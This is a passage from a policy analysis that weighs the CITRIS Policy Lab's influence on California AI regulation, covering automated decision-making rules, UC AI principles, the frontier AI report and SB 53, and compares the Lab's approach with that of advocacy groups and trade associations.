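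Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity told the board in July that companies would exploit this. She described a health insurer whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and predicted that such a company would say its doctors made the decisions. The agency could reply that such a cursory review doesn't meet its standard. But the company would first decide for itself whether it met the standard, and patients who never received a notice might not know there was anything to challenge.

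Consumer Watchdog criticised the definition on similar grounds in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*. The earlier wording also covered technology that helped "facilitate" a human decision.

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the main deadlines come later:

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Meet the requirements for ADMT used in significant decisions | 1 January 2027 |
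| Send the agency a summary of risk assessments and confirm their completion | 1 April 2028 |
| Certify a first cybersecurity audit | 1 April of 2028, 2029 or 2030, with the largest businesses first |

The ADMT requirements therefore haven't been tested in practice yet. The duty to carry out risk assessments began with the rules themselves.

#### How much credit the Lab can take

Very little of this is attributable to the Lab. Nonnecke had left the Lab by the July vote and may have left by the May meeting. The board's vote was unanimous, so the rules would have passed without hers.

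Board members also credited people other than Nonnecke with shaping the rules. In July and September Urban thanked the staff, de la Torre, Le and the agency's former director, Ashkan Soltani, for helping to develop them. Mactaggart called Worthe's contribution "really vital". Nobody singled out Nonnecke's contribution or mentioned the Lab in those remarks. This isn't conclusive, since speeches of thanks tend to favour people who are leaving or who did the drafting, but Nonnecke had been on the board for only a few months.

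Other people at Berkeley wanted quite different rules. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center spoke against the final text on behalf of a coalition of 70 labour and civil society groups. She said the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in the coalition's January letter. Nonnecke voted for the text, so it would be misleading to treat the rules as a product of Berkeley's expertise in general.

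Nonnecke's service on the California privacy agency's board is graded as participation by her as an individual. Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, replaced her on the board in January 2026, as Smalley reported in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board*.

### The University of California's AI principles

Nonnecke, the Lab's director, helped write the University of California's AI policy as co-chair of the UC Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published recommendations in October 2021 for adopting AI safely and ethically across the university. The university's responsible AI principles include transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. According to Vo, Nonnecke also joined the working group's successor, the UC AI Council, which is responsible for putting the principles into practice on every campus.

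The university created a body to carry out the working group's principles, so their use is documented. The Lab's share of the credit is less clear. Nonnecke was running the Lab when she co-chaired the group, so some credit seems fair. A co-chair has considerable influence over a group's recommendations, but she shared it with the other members, and the group answered to the university's president. Vo still counts this work among the Lab's most prominent activities.

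The University of California would probably have adopted similar principles with a different co-chair, although perhaps later and without a council to follow them up. By 2021 many companies, governments and universities had published AI principles, often under much the same headings.

Principles also have to change what a campus does. For example, a purchasing office might start asking vendors how they test for bias, or a university hospital might drop a tool that makes more mistakes about some patient groups than others. Vo described the Council's strategies as work still to come and gave no example of a campus applying the principles. The evidence therefore supports claims about what the university adopted, but not about how it has used AI since.

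Crittenden was more of an organiser. In February 2024 she chaired the first UC Academic Congress on Artificial Intelligence, where speakers from across the university discussed bias, privacy and the effects of AI on jobs. Nonnecke served on the programme committee, and both women joined a panel on using AI in the university's operations. The congress may have spread the principles among people who run campus systems, but CITRIS reported no policy resulting from it.

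## The frontier AI report and the comparison with advocacy groups

SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, is probably the most important California law with a recorded link to the CITRIS Policy Lab. The link is indirect, through Nonnecke and two of the Lab's affiliates, David Evan Harris and Jessica Newman, who reviewed the draft of a report that legislators used to write much of the bill. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 and industry associations fought over its wording, so the bill is also useful for comparing their methods with the Lab's.

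### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, carried both bills. SB 1047 was much stricter and would have required developers of the most expensive models to have outside auditors and a way to shut a model down completely. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, a first offence could have cost the developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power for training.

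In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted any California rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He asked three people to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers of the group's report, and several Berkeley researchers served as advisers or helped write and edit it. The report lists none of its writers or advisers under CITRIS's name.

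The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on 17 June 2025. It recommended that developers publish more about how they test models and handle risks. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents, as aviation and medicine already have. It took no position on any bill.

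SB 53 adopts much of this. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Any frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

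Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and quoted the report on incident reporting, whistleblowers and several other subjects. Wiener began his presentation to the committee with the veto and the working group, according to a CalMatters transcript.

Legislators did not adopt all of it. In early September 2025 they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, although the working group had stressed independent evaluation. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Staff said the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. The same committee later scheduled a hearing on the law's outcomes for 27 October 2026.

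### What the Lab's reviewers contributed

Twenty-four people reviewed the draft, which the working group released on 18 March 2025. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Ten of the 24 were at Berkeley. *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), in which Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced the draft, named the three leaders but no reviewers.

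CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report* describes Nonnecke, Harris and Newman as Lab affiliates. The working group listed only Nonnecke under CITRIS. It listed Harris under Berkeley's business school and Newman under CLTC, so the Lab has a weaker claim to Harris's and Newman's comments.

The reviewers' comments don't appear to be public, and comparing the March and June versions is only of limited help. The reviewers seem to have read the draft before its March release, so that version probably already reflected their advice. The working group then received more than 60 further submissions, which it summarised without naming anyone. A change made between March and June could have come from a reviewer, one of these submissions, or the writers themselves.

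For example, the writers strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on the computing power used to train a model. Nonnecke had made a similar criticism to legislators in February 2024, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, everyone who commented on these thresholds acknowledged significant flaws in them, even those who thought them necessary. The writers concluded that computing power could still serve as a first filter to find the developers that need a closer look.

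The Lab's role in the report therefore counts as participation. Committee staff relied on the report, but not necessarily on anything Nonnecke, Harris or Newman added to it.

### The Berkeley risk-management profile

Nonnecke had also helped write detailed advice for the companies that SB 53 covers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts NIST's voluntary framework for developers of large general-purpose models. Six of its eight authors were at CLTC, which published it, and Nonnecke was the only one listed under the Lab. The first version came out in 2023 and the update in January 2025, two months before the working group's draft.

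Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a larger model. Under the profile, it would first decide how much risk is unacceptable. It would then list the ways people might misuse the model, such as getting help with a biological weapon, and have a "red team" of testers try to make the model do those things. If the risk were too high, the company would stop until it could manage the risk. It would also track serious risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. It would record why it chose its safeguards and publish most of this, leaving out details that could help an attacker.

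The working group's 145 references do not include the profile. Newman's work did reach the report indirectly, through the *International AI Safety Report*, which she co-wrote and on which Bommasani and colleagues based their account of what frontier models can do and how they might cause harm. That international project had about a hundred contributors, so the Lab can't claim credit for it.

The profile and SB 53 do have a lot in common:

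| What the profile asks of developers | What SB 53 requires of large frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Set limits on acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed | Publish how they set risk thresholds and use assessments in deciding whether to deploy |
| Use safeguards such as independent audits and staged release | Describe their safeguards and their use of outside assessors |
| Track important risks that can't yet be measured | No direct equivalent |
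| Report risks to users, regulators and others | Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model |

The main difference is that the profile sets out good practice for developers, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose and follow their own practices. The similarities are weak evidence of influence because much of what the two share was already common. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The committee's staff named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as the bill's inspirations, and did not mention the profile.

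Staff also told the story of the boat-racing game that Nonnecke had described to the same committee 18 months earlier. The story is a favourite example in AI safety, and a footnote shows that staff took it from a book by Brian Christian, not from her testimony.

The profile could still be useful under the new law, which requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their plans. The profile is largely a guide to doing that. Any such influence would be on companies, after the Legislature had finished its work on the law.

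### How sponsors and trade associations work

A sponsor can suggest a bill's wording, recruit supporters, supply witnesses and advise the author on which amendments to accept. SB 53's three sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The committee's list of supporters has more than 50 entries, including unions, parents' groups and AI companies. The coalition is slightly smaller than the list suggests, since Encode appears under three names.

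Groups that don't sponsor a bill can still reach legislators through letters, which staff often quote at length. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before a penalty, and for a clear statement that developers aren't responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They also thanked Wiener for earlier changes, so they were evidently negotiating over the text as well as objecting to it.

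A bill hearing leaves much less room for argument. In another CalMatters transcript, Bauer-Kahan described the usual rules, which allow two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. Everyone else gives only a name, an organisation and a position, and can send written comments through the committee's website. By contrast, Nonnecke had a whole panel to herself at the informational hearing in 2024.

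AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, had a much smaller coalition. Bauer-Kahan sponsored it herself, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and three groups supported it. Oakland Privacy argued that a public register would help companies find qualified auditors. TechEquity Action argued that audits might have caught faulty systems before they denied people health insurance or unemployment benefits. Five industry groups opposed the bill. Some objected to its protections for auditors' employees, which they thought duplicated existing whistleblower law.

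Neither the Lab nor CITRIS is on the lists for SB 53 or AB 1405, and the Lab is not known to have registered a position on any California bill. Its absence from the AB 1405 list is more surprising, because Nonnecke had recommended oversight of auditors and the bill had few supporters. But she had left the Lab by the July 2025 Senate hearing.

### What the University allows

University rules partly explain the Lab's reticence. The University of California's *UCOP Policy Regarding Use of University Affiliation* (2024) requires employees who give an opinion as independent professionals to make clear that they don't speak for the University. A witness is supposed to say this right after giving a name and job title. Under other guidance from the University of California (2024), a dean who wants to take a position on a bill, for example, can write to legislators on personal letterhead and mention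 the job for identification, but can't use the University's letterhead or seal.

The University of California (2024) still circulates a May 1970 policy that bans speaking for the University without permission. The University's central office develops official positions on priority bills, according to UCOP's *Legislative Analysis*.

Academics can still help legislators. UC Davis' *Advocacy and Political Engagement* encourages people to share information with legislators. UCLA offers to help its researchers testify, but tells them not to endorse or oppose a bill in their university role unless the University has taken a position.

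Newman's support for SB 53 shows how a researcher can work within these rules. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted her endorsement in *What They Are Saying*, a press release urging Newsom to sign the bill. The office gave her title at CLTC but said she spoke "in her personal capacity". Nonnecke or Crittenden could presumably have endorsed a bill in the same way.

The rules don't fully explain the Lab's absence from the SB 53 list, however. The list includes the University of California, which had something to gain because the bill proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to be housed within the University if possible. It also includes the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, under its own name. The Center may have had permission, or the committee may have recorded an individual's support as the Center's. Either way, a Berkeley group's name could appear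 on such a list, so the Lab may have stayed off it by choice or because nobody thought to ask.

### Was the Lab measured and academic?

Crittenden spoke for CITRIS on a panel in Sacramento on 8 July 2025, alongside Jonathan Mehta Stein of an advocacy group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). The non-profit California Common Cause founded CITED in November 2023 to find state-level answers to threats such as deepfakes and disinformation.

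Asked what people misunderstand about technology and democracy, Crittenden said that striking fake images distract the public from less visible software, such as systems used to decide which neighbourhoods police patrol. Stein said that policymakers don't realise how little voters trust big technology companies. He accused the companies of lobbying for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and asked, "whose side are Sacramento leaders on?" He also told the audience that regulation was good politics, citing a Berkeley poll in which almost 75% of California voters saw AI, social media and big technology companies as a threat to democracy.

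Crittenden and Stein held fairly similar views, according to the transcript in Capitol Weekly's *Special Episode* (2025). Both worried about chatbots that give voters wrong information. Crittenden wanted policymakers, civil society groups and academics to work together more closely, and Stein agreed with her when he praised the EU's approach to rulemaking. Neither asked for a vote on a particular bill, but Stein named opponents and pressed legislators to choose a side, which Crittenden mostly did not do.

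The University's legislative director, Mario Guerrero, then asked from the audience whether the state should phase in expensive AI requirements, such as audits, because even the University was concerned about the cost. Crittenden described the University's AI principles and how its purchasing staff now discuss them with vendors, and she apologised for not quite answering the question. The question was awkward for her because a firm answer might have put her at odds with her employer.

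So "measured and academic" fairly describes Crittenden on that panel, but it fits Nonnecke less well. She had told legislators that the governor's executive order was short-sighted. In a 2019 opinion piece for Wired, she criticised AB 730, the state's new law on election deepfakes, as much too weak because it had too many loopholes and required too little of online platforms. According to the California Senate's elections committee, the law covered deceptive media about candidates but not other parts of the election process. In 2022 legislators extended it to 2027.

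CITED later turned a similar complaint into legislation. In 2024 it sponsored four bills on AI and elections, against heavy opposition from the technology industry. One of the bills, Assemblymember Marc Berman's AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and give users a way to report it. The League of Women Voters of California and Disability Rights California supported it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Newsom signed it that September, and Berman's office (2024) credited CITED as the sponsor. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the law because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

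AB 2655 resembles what Nonnecke had asked for, but by 2024 many people wanted platforms to do more about deepfakes. Harris is a more direct connection between the Lab and CITED. Stein called him a member of CITED's team who often travelled to Brussels to talk to EU regulators. CITRIS had described Harris as a Lab affiliate less than four months earlier. His work for CITED should be attributed to CITED, but the overlap makes it hard to treat the Lab's network as neutral.

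Nonnecke later moved to advocacy when she joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's *Brandie Nonnecke* lists her as senior policy director. In one of her articles there, she argues that state AI laws don't reduce public interest in AI tools and may increase their use. ARI isn't on the SB 53 list either. Her move doesn't show that the Lab had been an advocacy group, but she evidently didn't see policy research and advocacy as incompatible.

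### What each approach can achieve

The best evidence for the value of neutral experts is that Newsom, after vetoing a bill that advocates had fought for, turned to academics to find a version he could accept. Both sides then used the academics' work. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it followed the working group's principle of "trust but verify". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the group's warning against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, because SB 53 places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. The Chamber probably would not have relied on a paper by Encode Justice in the same way.

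The Lab had some of this credibility. Bauer-Kahan chose Nonnecke to open the 2024 hearing. A witness known for backing one of that year's bills would have been an odd choice. Legislators from both parties may also find it easier to ask basic questions of someone who isn't seeking their vote on a bill, but nobody seems to have measured whether California legislators trust university witnesses more than advocates.

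Neutral experts have much less control than a bill's sponsors over what happens to their advice. When legislators dropped the audits from SB 53, the working group's authors could not easily object, because they had said they weren't arguing for any bill. Nonnecke had warned legislators about careless auditors, and her profile recommended independent audits, but the Lab had no registered position that Wiener would have had to consider. A sponsor could have threatened to withdraw its support or offered to give up something else to keep the audits.

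SB 53's sponsors still backed the bill after the amendments, so they evidently accepted the loss. They may have judged a weaker law better than a second veto. Advocates can make that kind of bargain, but their technical advice may then reflect what they think can pass, which is a reason for legislators to be careful with it.
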